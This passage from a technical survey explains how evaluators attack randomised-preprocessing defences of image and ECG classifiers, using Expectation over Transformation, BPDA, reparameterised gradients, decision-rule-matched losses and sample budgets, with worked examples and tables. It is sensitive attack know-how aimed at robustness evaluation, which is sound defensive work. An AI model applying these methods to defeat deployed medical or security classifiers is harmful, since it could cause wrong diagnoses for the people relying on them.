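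An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can average them over repeated queries, instead of averaging gradients. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this on 2,000 small images, repeating each query up to ten times in the main comparison. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence and about 70% against two others. It did worse against the paper's own defence, which multiplies the scores by a random factor.

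Averaging can only remove the part of a defence that varies. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out that when a defence shifts the scores in a consistent direction, more queries reduce the variance, but the average still contains the shift. This is less of a concern for a white-box attacker, since the shift is part of the function whose gradient they compute.

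### Why the attacker can average gradients

The attacker wants the gradient of the average loss, but the algorithm computes an average of gradients. EOT relies on the two being equal:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(f(t_\theta(x+\delta)), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\nabla_\delta L(f(t_\theta(x+\delta)), y)\right].$$

If the system chooses from a finite list, such as the 12,528 patterns of the resizing defence, the expectation is a weighted sum. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the identity holds whenever each term has a gradient and the weights don't depend on δ.

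For a continuous distribution, such as Gaussian noise, the expectation is an integral, and moving a derivative inside an integral needs more justification. *PASOA* (2024), a paper on choosing experiments, gives sufficient conditions for a closely related problem. The function must be differentiable for almost every draw, and the size of its gradient must stay below a bound that depends only on the draw and has a finite average. The bound keeps rare draws with very large gradients from making this step invalid.

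Many neural networks don't quite meet the first condition, because their loss has kinks where the slope changes abruptly. Kinks are a less serious problem than jumps, and they do no harm if the loss is continuous, its slopes obey the same kind of bound, and a random draw almost never lands exactly on a kink.

Suppose, for example, that the preprocessing adds uniform noise between −½ and +½ and then rounds to a whole number. An input of 3.2 becomes 3 in 80% of runs and 4 in the other 20%, so the average output is 3.2. An input of 3.3 gives an average of 3.3, so the average output has a slope of 1. But the rounding function is flat except at the jumps, so the gradient in each run is 0, and averaging over more runs still gives 0. BPDA can fix this by treating rounding as if it left the value unchanged when computing gradients, which gives the correct slope.

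The identity also requires the distribution of θ to stay the same when the perturbation changes. A system that sets its noise level from the amplitude of the recording breaks this condition, because the attacker can then influence the noise.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a small example of a gradient estimator failing. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to b has an average of b/2, so the average rises by ½ for each unit of b. A common estimator that differentiates the probability density gives −½ instead, because it doesn't account for the upper end of the range moving with b.

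The attacker can often avoid the problem by rewriting the draw. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, then b·u has the same distribution as the original number, but the random part no longer depends on b. The derivative of b·u with respect to b is u, which averages to the correct value, ½. In the same way, an evaluator can write amplitude-dependent noise as fixed standard noise multiplied by a function of the recording, then differentiate through that function.

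### A random notch filter

A small example shows what averaging gains and what it gives up. Suppose a classifier's score depends on the amplitudes of three sine waves, at 10, 50 and 60 Hz, with weights of 1, 3 and 3:

$$s = a_{10} + 3a_{50} + 3a_{60}.$$

Before classification, a notch filter removes either the 50 Hz or the 60 Hz wave with equal probability. The attacker tries to move the score as far as possible by adding a perturbation δ = (δ₁₀, δ₅₀, δ₆₀) with an ℓ2 norm of 1 before the signal is filtered.

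If the filter removes 50 Hz, the gradient is (1, 0, 3). An attacker who prepares only for this draw divides the gradient by √10 to give it unit length. The resulting perturbation shifts the score by √10, or about 3.16, when the filter removes 50 Hz. When the filter removes 60 Hz, only the 10 Hz part of the perturbation gets through, and the shift is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

EOT averages the two gradients, (1, 0, 3) and (1, 3, 0), to get (1, 1.5, 1.5). The length of this vector is √5.5, so the perturbation is (1, 1.5, 1.5)/√5.5. The shift is (1 + 3 × 1.5)/√5.5 = 2.35 under either filter.

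| Perturbation prepared for | Amplitudes at 10, 50 and 60 Hz | Shift if 50 Hz is removed | Shift if 60 Hz is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 Hz notch only | 0.32, 0, 0.95 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Both notches (EOT) | 0.43, 0.64, 0.64 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| No filter at all | 0.23, 0.69, 0.69 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

If a shift of more than 2 changes the label, the perturbation for a single draw works only half the time, because it fits that draw too closely, while the EOT perturbation works every time. The attack that ignores the filter also works every time here, because the two notches are equally likely and the weights at 50 and 60 Hz are equal.

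A small fixed sample can cause the same problem. Suppose an attacker draws four filters once, three of which happen to remove 50 Hz, and uses those four at every step. The average gradient is (1, 0.75, 2.25), which gives shifts of 3.01 and 1.26, so with a margin of 2 this attack also fails half the time. Drawing new filters at every step lets such imbalances even out. The fixed set of patterns that Xie and colleagues used had the same weakness.

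With a margin of 2.7, however, the EOT perturbation never changes the label, while the perturbation optimised for a single draw still changes it half the time. EOT maximises the average shift rather than the share of draws on which the label changes. No perturbation of this size could change the label under both filters, because the average of the two shifts can't exceed 2.35, so at least one of them must be below the margin.

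The random notch therefore provides some protection in this example. The largest shift in the score that the attacker can rely on is 2.35, about a quarter less than the 3.16 they could achieve every time if the notch always removed 50 Hz. But at a margin of 2, an evaluator who tested only the single-draw attack would report 50% robust accuracy for a single run, when the true figure is zero.

### Universal perturbations and data augmentation

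Two other methods also average over many cases, and it is easy to confuse them with EOT. For a universal perturbation, the attacker averages over recordings x and their labels y. In training-time augmentation, the designer averages over transformations but adjusts the network's weights w. For a fixed budget, the three problems are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{EOT:} \quad & \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(f_w(t_\theta(x+\delta)), y)\right] \\
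\text{Universal perturbation:} \quad & \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_w(x+\delta), y)\right] \\
\text{Augmentation:} \quad & \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(f_w(t_\theta(x)), y)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Basic EOT produces a perturbation for one recording, and that perturbation may have no effect on another person's ECG. Universal perturbations are designed to work across inputs, but in preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal image perturbations did not automatically survive transformations. The late-starting EEG perturbation of Zhang and colleagues suggests the same limitation.

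An attacker who needs both properties can average over recordings and transformations together by drawing a new recording and a new θ in the inner loop. This makes the problem harder because a single δ must work for more cases within the same budget.

The boundary between the two can blur in practice. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack on road signs that averages over photographs of the same kind of sign. This is formally an average over inputs, but the photographs differ mainly in angle, distance and lighting, so they serve as samples of the physical transformations. Several ECGs from one person, recorded with slightly different electrode contact, could be used similarly.

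Augmentation helps the defender by changing the weights to lower the average loss, while EOT keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise that loss. If augmentation stops after training, an evaluator can attack the classifier with plain PGD. EOT is needed when the random step also runs at test time, or when the perturbation is subject to variation that the attacker can't control.

Attackers also average over transformations to make a perturbation transfer to a model they can't inspect. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) uses the same averaged gradient over transformed copies of an image for this purpose. The transformations only keep the perturbation from fitting one network too closely, and the target system may not contain any of them, so success in such an experiment is weak evidence that the attack would defeat a random defence.

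## What the method assumes

A failed EOT attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack had a fair chance of working. The evaluator needs useful gradients through the preprocessing and a transformation distribution that matches the system's own. Optimising the average loss also has to make sense given how the system combines its runs into a label. Evaluators have got each of these wrong, usually making the defence look better than it was.

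### Usable gradients

EOT requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation for each fixed draw of θ. It doesn't require a gradient with respect to θ, so random shifts are less of an obstacle than they may seem. If the shift is a whole number of samples, the gradient moves back by the same amount, as described earlier. If the shift is 12.5 samples with linear interpolation, each output is the average of two neighbouring inputs and has a slope of ½ with respect to each.

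Other steps contain a jump or a yes-or-no decision, and there the gradient leaves something out:

| Step | Gradient for a fixed draw | What the gradient leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear filter, gain change, interpolated shift | Exact | Nothing |
| Additive noise | Exact | Nothing, if the noise doesn't depend on the signal |
| Division by the recording's own standard deviation | Exact | Nothing |
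| Quantisation | Zero except at the jumps | The whole effect of the perturbation |
| Beat detection, with a window cut around each beat | Correct for the voltages inside the window | The effect on where the window falls |
| Hard artefact rejection | Correct for segments that pass, zero for the rest | Whether a segment passes |

A zero gradient is easy to notice because PGD never leaves its starting point. The partial gradients in the last two rows are a bigger risk. An attack on a chain with a beat detector will run normally and may lower accuracy, but its gradient doesn't point towards perturbations that make the detector miss a beat or cut the window in the wrong place.

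BPDA is the usual remedy. The attack runs the real step T on the way forward, so the network receives what it would receive in use. On the way back, the attack uses the slopes of a differentiable substitute S instead. If g is the gradient at the output of T, the attack computes

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_S(x)^{\top} g,$$

where J_S is the matrix of slopes of S. The simplest substitute is the identity, S(x) = x, which passes g back unchanged.

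The identity is a good approximation for steps that barely change the signal, but a poor one for steps that delay or invert it. The 12-bit digitisation described earlier changes each voltage by at most about 1.2 microvolts, so ignoring it in the backward pass does little harm. If a chain delays a 300 Hz recording by 12 samples, the identity assigns each slope to a voltage 40 milliseconds too late, which can be enough to miss a feature as sharp as the QRS complex. If the chain inverts the polarity on some runs, every slope on those runs has the wrong sign. Delays and inversions both have exact gradients, so an evaluator has no reason to approximate them.

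Another option is to replace the awkward step in both directions. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner replace rounding with

$$\lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3,$$

where ⌊x⌉ is the nearest whole number. An input of 3.4 then becomes 3.064, with a slope of 0.48 instead of 0. The attack now works on slightly different preprocessing from the original, so an evaluator who does this should score the result on the real chain.

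### What a poor substitute can hide

Raff and colleagues had tested their image defence BaRT, the Barrage of Random Transforms, with a more elaborate form of BPDA. They trained a small neural network to imitate the output of each transformation and sent the gradient back through that network. The original code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and compared several ways of computing the gradient. They used 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each run applied ten transformations in random order, and each attack took 40 PGD steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, about 6% of the pixel range.

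| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy with the full set of transformations | Accuracy with differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned BPDA for most steps | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every step | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, learned BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The right-hand column is the clearest evidence. Every step there has an exact gradient, and the three attacks differ only in how they approximate it, so the 39-point gap between 65.3% and 26.1% comes entirely from poor approximations. A stronger attack could push the full defence below 25%, since these attacks used a basic optimiser that the same team later improved.

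It is surprising that a trained imitation did worse than pretending the transformations weren't there. Sitawarin and colleagues offer four possible reasons:

- Each output pixel of the imitation network depended only on input pixels less than 11 places away in each direction. The images were 224 pixels across, and a random crop can move a pixel much further than that.
- Training may have ended at a poor solution.
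- The networks had learned from untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that earlier steps had already changed.
- The gradient passes back through the whole chain of transformations, so one bad approximation can ruin it.

The measure of quality may also have been misleading. All the imitations had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the perturbation budget of 0.063. The training also compared only outputs, not slopes, and two functions can have similar outputs but very different slopes.

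The limited reach would matter for signals too. At 300 Hz, each output of a one-dimensional network of the same design would depend only on input within about 37 milliseconds on either side, so the network could not reproduce a random window that starts up to a second late. The exact gradient of that window can be computed in a few lines of code.

### Steps built to defeat the gradient

Some defenses are designed to deny the attacker usable gradients. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* that BPDA needs a step whose output stays close to its input, and that EOT needs a step with a gradient. They therefore combined non-differentiable compression with random changes that make the image very different from the original. One version resizes and pads the image, and the other drops and displaces pixels.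 They report that attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with EOT.

The argument about BPDA applies to the identity, which is only one possible substitute. Once the system has drawn the random numbers, dropping and displacing pixels just rearranges the original image, so the attacker can differentiate that step exactly and needs the identity only for the compression. This mixture of exact and approximate gradients worked best against BaRT, so a test that used the identity for every step would be weak.

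The argument about EOT is also too strong. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr also applied their ten-sample attack to JPEG compression of random quality, which is non-differentiable. They treated the compression as the identity in the backward pass, and it added only marginal robustness.

A gradient can also exist but take too much memory to compute. DiffPure, the image defence that adds noise and then cleans the image with a generative model, cleans in many small steps, and ordinary differentiation has to store the intermediate values from every step. The original evaluation used an approximate gradient and reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. *ADBM* (2024) repeated the test with the full gradient, many EOT samples and many attack steps, and measured 45.8%.

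*Checkpointing* made the full gradient practical to compute. The attack stores only the image between one cleaning step and the next, then recomputes each step when the gradient reaches it. This takes more time but needs the working memory of only one step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used it against several defences of this kind in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They got a similar result for a defence built like DiffPure, with accuracy of 42.8% to 45.7% depending on how they scored it. An evaluator would face the same memory problem with an ECG denoiser that works in hundreds of steps.

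### A known transformation distribution

A mismatch with the true distribution is hardest to avoid when some of the variation comes from outside the system, such as variation in when a perturbation reaches the sensor.

If the attacker's distribution is too narrow, the perturbation works on the cases that the distribution covers and fails on the rest, as happened with the small fixed set of patterns in the original test of random resizing. If the distribution is too wide, the attack uses part of its perturbation budget on preprocessing that the system never applies. In the random-notch example of the previous section, suppose that the system always removes 50 Hz but the attacker believes that it removes 50 Hz or 60 Hz with equal probability. EOT then shifts the score by 2.35, while an attacker who knew the filter would shift it by 3.16. If the label changes at a shift of 3, the evaluator would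 report perfect robustness even though the informed attacker would always succeed.

An overly narrow distribution is easier to detect than an overly wide one, because testing on the real system shows that the perturbation works much worse there than on the attacker's own draws. In the example with the overly wide distribution, the shift is 2.35 under both of the attacker's filters and on the real system, so the same comparison shows no mismatch. The evaluator would have to try narrower distributions as well.

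The attacker can also leave out a step or model the wrong one. Arnab and colleagues tested this in 2017 on their pixel-labelling network. They prepared attacks for each of four random transformations and for no transformation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and tried each attack against every kind of preprocessing. The table gives the percentage overlap between the network's regions and the true ones, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

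| Attack prepared for | Tested with JPEG | Tested with blur | Tested with colour jitter | Tested with random greyscale | Tested with no preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.7 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 11.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.9 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 49.3 | 14.4 |
| Colour jitter | 17.2 | 21.3 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 12.0 |
| Random greyscale | 17.4 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 | 24.4 |
| No preprocessing | 47.7 | 43.5 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 15.5 |

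When the attack left out the JPEG step, the network looked more than twice as robust as it was, with an overlap of 47.7 instead of 19.7. Modelling the wrong step could be worse than modelling none. Against random greyscale, the attack designed for JPEG left an overlap of 50.0, while the attack that ignored preprocessing left 25.2.

The correct model didn't always give the strongest attack either. Against JPEG, the attacks built for colour jitter and greyscale both did slightly better than the one built for JPEG, perhaps because the JPEG attack had to rely on the identity approximation. An evaluator should therefore try several plausible distributions and report the most damaging result. These image results can't show how large the gaps would be in a chain of biosignal filters.

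Even with the right distribution, drawing samples independently is not always best. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a random defence of their own that also randomised the order of its transformations. Ordinary EOT left its accuracy at 70.8%. When they used the same order for all draws within an attack step and let the other random choices vary, the gradients were more similar and accuracy fell to 51.4%.

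### Which decision does the attack have to change?

A classifier with random preprocessing can output the label from a single run, the class with the highest average score over many runs, or the most common label over many runs (a majority vote). The same perturbation may cause an error under one of these rules but not another.

The random-notch example shows this if the label changes only when the score shifts by more than 3. The perturbation prepared for the 50 Hz notch alone shifts the score by 3.16 or 0.32, depending on which notch is applied, so it changes the label in one of the two cases. The EOT perturbation shifts the score by 2.35 with either notch, so it doesn't change the label in either case.

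| Decision rule | Perturbation for the 50 Hz notch | EOT perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | Wrong half the time | Never wrong |
| Average score over many runs | Never wrong (average shift 1.74) | Never wrong (average shift 2.35) |
| Majority of an odd number of runs | Wrong half the time | Never wrong |

Expectation over transformation (EOT) gives the right answer if the system classifies using an averaged score, because it finds the largest possible average shift and that shift is too small to change the classification. But if the system uses a single run, EOT still gives a robust accuracy of 100%, even though a simpler attack makes the system wrong half the time.

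The contrast is sharper if the filter removes 50 Hz in 60% of runs. The perturbation for the 50 Hz notch then changes the label in about 60% of runs, so a majority vote over 101 runs is wrong about 98% of the time. This perturbation shifts the score by only 2.02 on average, so averaging the scores would still give the correct label. The EOT perturbation, recomputed for the new probabilities, shifts the score by 2.69 or 1.93, depending on the run, and never changes the label.

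*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls a loss *consistent* if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and warns that with an inconsistent loss even a perfect optimiser can miss a successful perturbation. The average shift is consistent when the decision rule averages scores, but not when it uses a single run or a vote. For those two rules, the attack needs a loss that levels off once a run is wrong, so that the optimiser gains nothing by pushing that run further. The average of such a loss is close to the share of wrong runs.

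### The mean of the loss or the loss of the mean

Even for an averaged score, basic EOT does not quite match the decision. It computes a loss for each run and averages the losses, while the system averages the scores first:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[L(f(t_\theta(x+\delta)), y)\right] \quad \text{against} \quad L\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[f(t_\theta(x+\delta))\right], y\right).$$

Averaging the losses and averaging the probabilities can rank perturbations differently. In an earlier example, one perturbation gave the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 under two equally likely transformations, and another gave it 0.2 under both. The mean cross-entropy loss was 4.66 for the first perturbation and 1.61 for the second, so an attack maximising that mean would choose the first. If the attack averages the probabilities before computing the loss, they are 0.45 and 0.2, with losses of 0.80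 and 1.61. It then chooses the second perturbation, which is the right choice against a system that averages probabilities.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the difference on their tuned defence, which averaged probabilities over 20 runs and was 89% accurate without an attack. With 800 steps and ten draws per step, attacking the mean loss reduced accuracy to 71.7%, and attacking the loss of the mean probability reduced it to 65.1%. A third attack reduced it to 58.3% by averaging the *logits*, the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and maximising the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true one. After 50 steps, the three attacks were within two percentage points of each other, so a short test could easily have missed these differences.

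The attack that exactly matched the system's decision rule was not the strongest. Sitawarin and colleagues link the third attack's advantage to gradients that vary less between random draws. The objective therefore has to reflect the decision rule and also be one that PGD can optimise with a limited number of samples.

### Judging success on a stable average

When the labels themselves are random, the evaluator also has to decide when an attack has succeeded. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argued that most tests were unfair to the defence. Their own defence cleaned an image with 1,500 small random steps before classification. They defined the classifier as the average over all possible runs,

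$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[f(t_\theta(x))\right],$$

which is a fixed function of x even though each run is random. An attack succeeds, on this definition, only if it changes the label that F assigns.

The evaluator has to estimate F from a finite number of runs. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about 10 runs but was consistently correct with about 150. A test with few runs can therefore record a chance error on such an image as a successful attack.

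Repeated checks make this worse. Suppose an image has a 5% chance of getting a wrong label on each run, whatever the attacker does. If the evaluator checks once after each of 50 attack steps and stops at the first error, the attack has a 92% chance of being counted as a success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Hill and colleagues avoided this by averaging 15 runs at each attack step and accepting a wrong label only if a separate set of 150 runs confirmed it.

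A 2026 paper by Du and colleagues, which Hill also co-wrote, supports this concern. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion defences, reportedly reduced one defence's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues rescored the attack with 50 runs per image, the defence's accuracy was 61.6%. They warn that counting an attack as successful as soon as one run succeeds can overstate its effectiveness, although the two tests may also have used different images.

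Averaging doesn't always favour the defence, however. The next table gives their results for attacks with 20 draws per step on CIFAR-10.

| Defence and attack | Accuracy with a single run | Accuracy with 50 averaged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion, no attack | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| Continuous diffusion, DiffAttack | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Continuous diffusion, full gradient | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| Discrete diffusion, no attack | 85.7% | 92.9% |
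| Discrete diffusion, DiffAttack | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| Discrete diffusion, full gradient | 40.2% | 35.3% |

Averaging the runs on an image almost always gives a correct result if most of the runs are correct, and a wrong one if most are wrong. Averaging therefore helped against the weaker attack and hurt against the stronger one.

Careful scoring doesn't correct for poor gradients, either. Hill and colleagues reported 54.9% robust accuracy, but their attack used the identity approximation for the cleaning steps. Du and colleagues found that a defence of the same general type kept only 6.1% under the full gradient. The two models may differ in other ways, but Du and colleagues say that approximate gradients had made such defences look more secure than they were.

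The argument for a stable average is strong if the product averages its runs. If a wearable device instead filters each recording once and reports the result, a random error is still an error for the wearer, and an average over 150 runs doesn't measure how the device performs in use. The fair measure for such a device is the share of single runs that give a wrong result, estimated on new random draws of the preprocessing after the attack has finished and compared with the same share without an attack.

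### Is EOT a transfer attack?

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, raise the opposite complaint, that EOT makes random defences look too robust. A *transfer attack* prepares a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Liu and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack because it optimises against the average over all draws, but the system classifies the image with a single draw.

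To measure the mismatch, Liu and Wei fixed the random numbers inside a diffusion defence and attacked that fixed version, using the same numbers in the attack and the test. The directions of the EOT attack and this fixed-draw attack had a mean correlation of 0.17, where 1 would mean identical directions. Attacks prepared for two different fixed draws had a correlation of 0.08. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86% without an attack. The defence kept it at 59.3% under EOT and 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers. Liu and Wei call 23.7% the genuine robustness and attribute the rest of the 59.3% to randomness that hides useful gradients.

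In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues had already described an attack on a random defence as partly a transfer attack, because the perturbation has to work on draws the attacker hasn't seen. They borrowed four techniques from research on transfer attacks, and only one helped in every setting.

The low correlation is weaker evidence against EOT than it may seem. If attacks for different draws have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the best single direction has an average correlation of about √ρ with all of them when there are many draws. For ρ = 0.08 that is about 0.29, so even a perfect compromise would correlate only weakly with the best attack for a particular draw. The measured 0.17 leaves room for improvement, but most of its distance from 1 is due to how much the best attack changes from draw to draw.

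An attacker who can't predict the draw has to live with that. If S is 1 when a perturbation causes a wrong label and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\max_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[S(\theta, \delta)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_\delta S(\theta, \delta)\right].$$

On the left, the attacker chooses one perturbation for all draws. On the right, the attacker learns the draw first, which can only help. In the random-notch example with a margin of 3, an attacker who knows the filter always succeeds, the best attacker who doesn't know it succeeds half the time, and EOT never succeeds. Half of the gap between EOT and the fully informed attacker comes from a flaw in the EOT objective, and the other half is real protection from the filter's unpredictability. Under Liu and Wei's division, both halves count as hidden gradients.

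If Liu and Wei's fixed-draw attack was close to the strongest possible, their defence's robust accuracy against an attacker who can't predict the draw is between 23.7% and 59.3%. Later results suggest that it is well below 59.3%. Du and colleagues' full-gradient attack with EOT reduced a similar defence's accuracy to 40.2% on single runs, although the networks and test images may not be comparable. Liu and Wei also expect that EOT with many more samples would align better with the fixed-draw attack and reduce accuracy further.

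The two positions apply to different systems, so they conflict less than they appear to. If a system averages many runs, EOT attacks the function that the system actually uses, and the attack doesn't have to transfer to a different one. Du and colleagues still hold this view in 2026 and focus on better gradients and more runs. If a system uses a single run, Liu and Wei are right that EOT optimises something else, but the remedy is a loss that tracks the share of wrong runs rather than an attacker who knows the draw. Their fixed-draw score is still useful as a lower estimate, and it is the relevant score if the attacker can predict the random numbers, for example because a device restarts with the same seed.

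## How many samples the attack needs

Every extra draw in an EOT step requires computing another gradient. An evaluator with limited computing time has to divide it between draws, steps and recordings, and a poor division can make a weak defence look strong.

### Counting gradients

Gao and colleagues measure the strength of an attack on one image by the number of gradients it computes, which is k × m for k steps with m draws each. For a whole test, the count also depends on the number of recordings N and restarts R:

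$$C = N \times R \times k \times m.$$

A restart runs the attack again from another random starting point within the perturbation budget, and the evaluator keeps the most damaging result.

Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 ECGs with 100 steps, 30 draws per step and no restarts. That takes 3 million gradients. If each one takes 10 milliseconds and they run one after another, the test lasts about 8.3 hours. With one draw per step, it needs 100,000 gradients and lasts about 17 minutes. Running the attack from five starting points would raise these times to about 42 hours with 30 draws per step and 83 minutes with one.

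Scoring can also take a large share of the time. Gao and colleagues used a majority vote over 500 runs for each image. The same vote on 1,000 ECGs would take 500,000 runs. These runs need no gradients, but if each takes a third as long as a gradient, scoring takes about 28 minutes, longer than the single-draw attack.

### Memory and batching

The attack takes less time if the processor can handle many inputs at once. Gao and colleagues describe the two extremes in their appendix. If memory holds only B inputs, an attack on B recordings must process k × m batches one after another. If memory holds m × B inputs, all the draws for a step fit into one batch, and the attack needs only k batches. Both cases compute the same number of gradients, but the second can finish up to m times faster.

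A 30-second ECG stored as 9,000 32-bit numbers takes up 36 kilobytes. The backward pass needs much more memory because it uses the intermediate values from every layer. A network with 20 layers and 64 values per time step in each layer would store about 46 megabytes per copy of the recording. Thirty draws would need about 1.4 gigabytes, and a batch of 16 recordings with 30 draws per recording would need about 22 gigabytes.

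If the draws don't fit in memory, the evaluator can process them in smaller groups and add up the gradients. For basic EOT, this gives exactly the same step. An attack on the averaged scores needs an extra pass because its loss depends on the average over all the draws. The evaluator can run every draw once without gradients to get that average, save the random numbers, and then repeat the same draws in groups to compute the gradients.

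Draws are harder to batch when each one applies different operations in a different order, because the processor can't run them as copies of one calculation. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin and colleagues kept the same order for all draws within a step, which strengthened the attack and let them apply each transformation to the whole batch.

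A large preprocessing model can make even one draw slow and memory-intensive. When Gao and colleagues tried to attack DiffPure in 2022, a batch of eight small CIFAR-10 images took several hours on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, and a single ImageNet image did not fit in the card's memory.

### Noise in the averaged gradient

If the slope for one voltage varies between draws with standard deviation s, the average over m independent draws has a standard error of s/√m. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many draws.

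PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so what matters is how often the averaged slope has the right sign. For a slope with mean μ, the normal approximation gives

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{m}}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table uses a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Draws per step | Standard error | Chance of the right sign |
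|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

A 95% chance would take about 270 draws. Sitawarin and colleagues found similarly inconsistent gradient signs on their image defence. They took the signs of gradients from single draws, so that every entry was +1 or −1, and measured an average variance of 0.97 per pixel, out of a maximum of 1. That corresponds to a typical pixel having its more common sign in only about 59% of draws. With the order of transformations fixed, the variance was 0.94, which corresponds to about 62%.

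### Averaging across steps

An attack that samples the random preprocessing once per step still averages over the randomness, because its perturbation is the sum of many steps and their errors partly cancel. This works well only if the steps are small.

This example assumes that the distribution of the slope in the table doesn't change as the perturbation grows. With one draw per step, the voltage moves in the right direction with probability 0.54 and the wrong direction with probability 0.46, and clipping keeps it between −ε and +ε. With steps of ε/10, the voltage keeps wandering, and its long-run average position is only 0.50ε. Reducing the steps to ε/100 raises the average to 0.94ε. EOT-100 reaches 0.98ε even with the larger steps because it rarely moves the voltage the wrong way.

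The two successful versions of the attack need a similar number of gradients. At its average speed, the version with one draw and small steps needs about 1,250 gradients to cover the distance from zero to ε. EOT-100 needs about 15 of the larger steps at 100 gradients each, or about 1,500 gradients.

A standard result from optimisation theory, which Sitawarin and colleagues cite, also suggests that averaging within a step isn't essential. For a smooth, convex problem and gradients with standard deviation σ, the error after k steps is of order 1/k + σ/√k. Averaging m draws replaces σ with σ/√m, so the error becomes

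$$O\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{km}}\right).$$

The second term depends only on the total number of gradients, km. For a fixed total, a larger m leaves fewer steps and makes the first term worse. The formula's assumptions don't hold for an attack on a neural network, because the problem isn't convex and PGD moves by the sign of the gradient. The formula is therefore a reason to try m = 1, but it doesn't prove that m = 1 is best.

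### Published attacks without EOT

Gao and colleagues attacked five image defences that earlier evaluators had broken by averaging gradients. They used the evaluators' code with the number of draws, m, set to one, and in some cases made the steps smaller or took more of them.

| Defence | Original steps × draws | Original gradients | Original success | Gradients with m = 1 | Success with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
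| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon and colleagues) | 500 × 10 | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation (Xiao and colleagues) | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection (Roth and colleagues) | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

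Random cropping is the clearest example of averaging across steps. The defence cuts 30 random patches from the image and takes a majority vote on the label. The original attack averaged the loss over 30 patches at every step. The new attack used one random patch per step, with steps a hundred times smaller, and still fooled the 30-patch vote on 99.0% of the images.

The last two defences are less relevant to stochastic preprocessing. Xiao and colleagues' network is deterministic. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the loss jump, so the attackers added random noise around the image to smooth out the jumps. The figure of 1,000 draws is nominal, because the original attack increased the number from 100 to 20,000 as it ran. Roth and colleagues' defence checks whether an image is suspiciously stable under added noise, instead of randomising the classifier's input.

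These results show that breaking the five defences did not require a special attack, but they are weaker evidence that m = 1 uses gradients more efficiently. The original evaluators wanted to break the defences and had little reason to minimise the number of gradients they computed. Perhaps 20 steps with ten draws each would also have broken random resizing, using the same 200 gradients.

Gao and colleagues made one comparison between using several draws per step and taking more steps with one draw each, on a defence that rotates the image at random by up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradients per image, ten steps of five draws and 50 steps of one draw both succeeded on 100% of images in an untargeted attack and on 99.0% in a targeted one. These rates are too close to the maximum to show which approach is more efficient. On the discontinuous network, the two approaches lowered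 accuracy at almost the same rate per gradient, as long as the attack with one draw per step took smaller steps.

### When averaging helps

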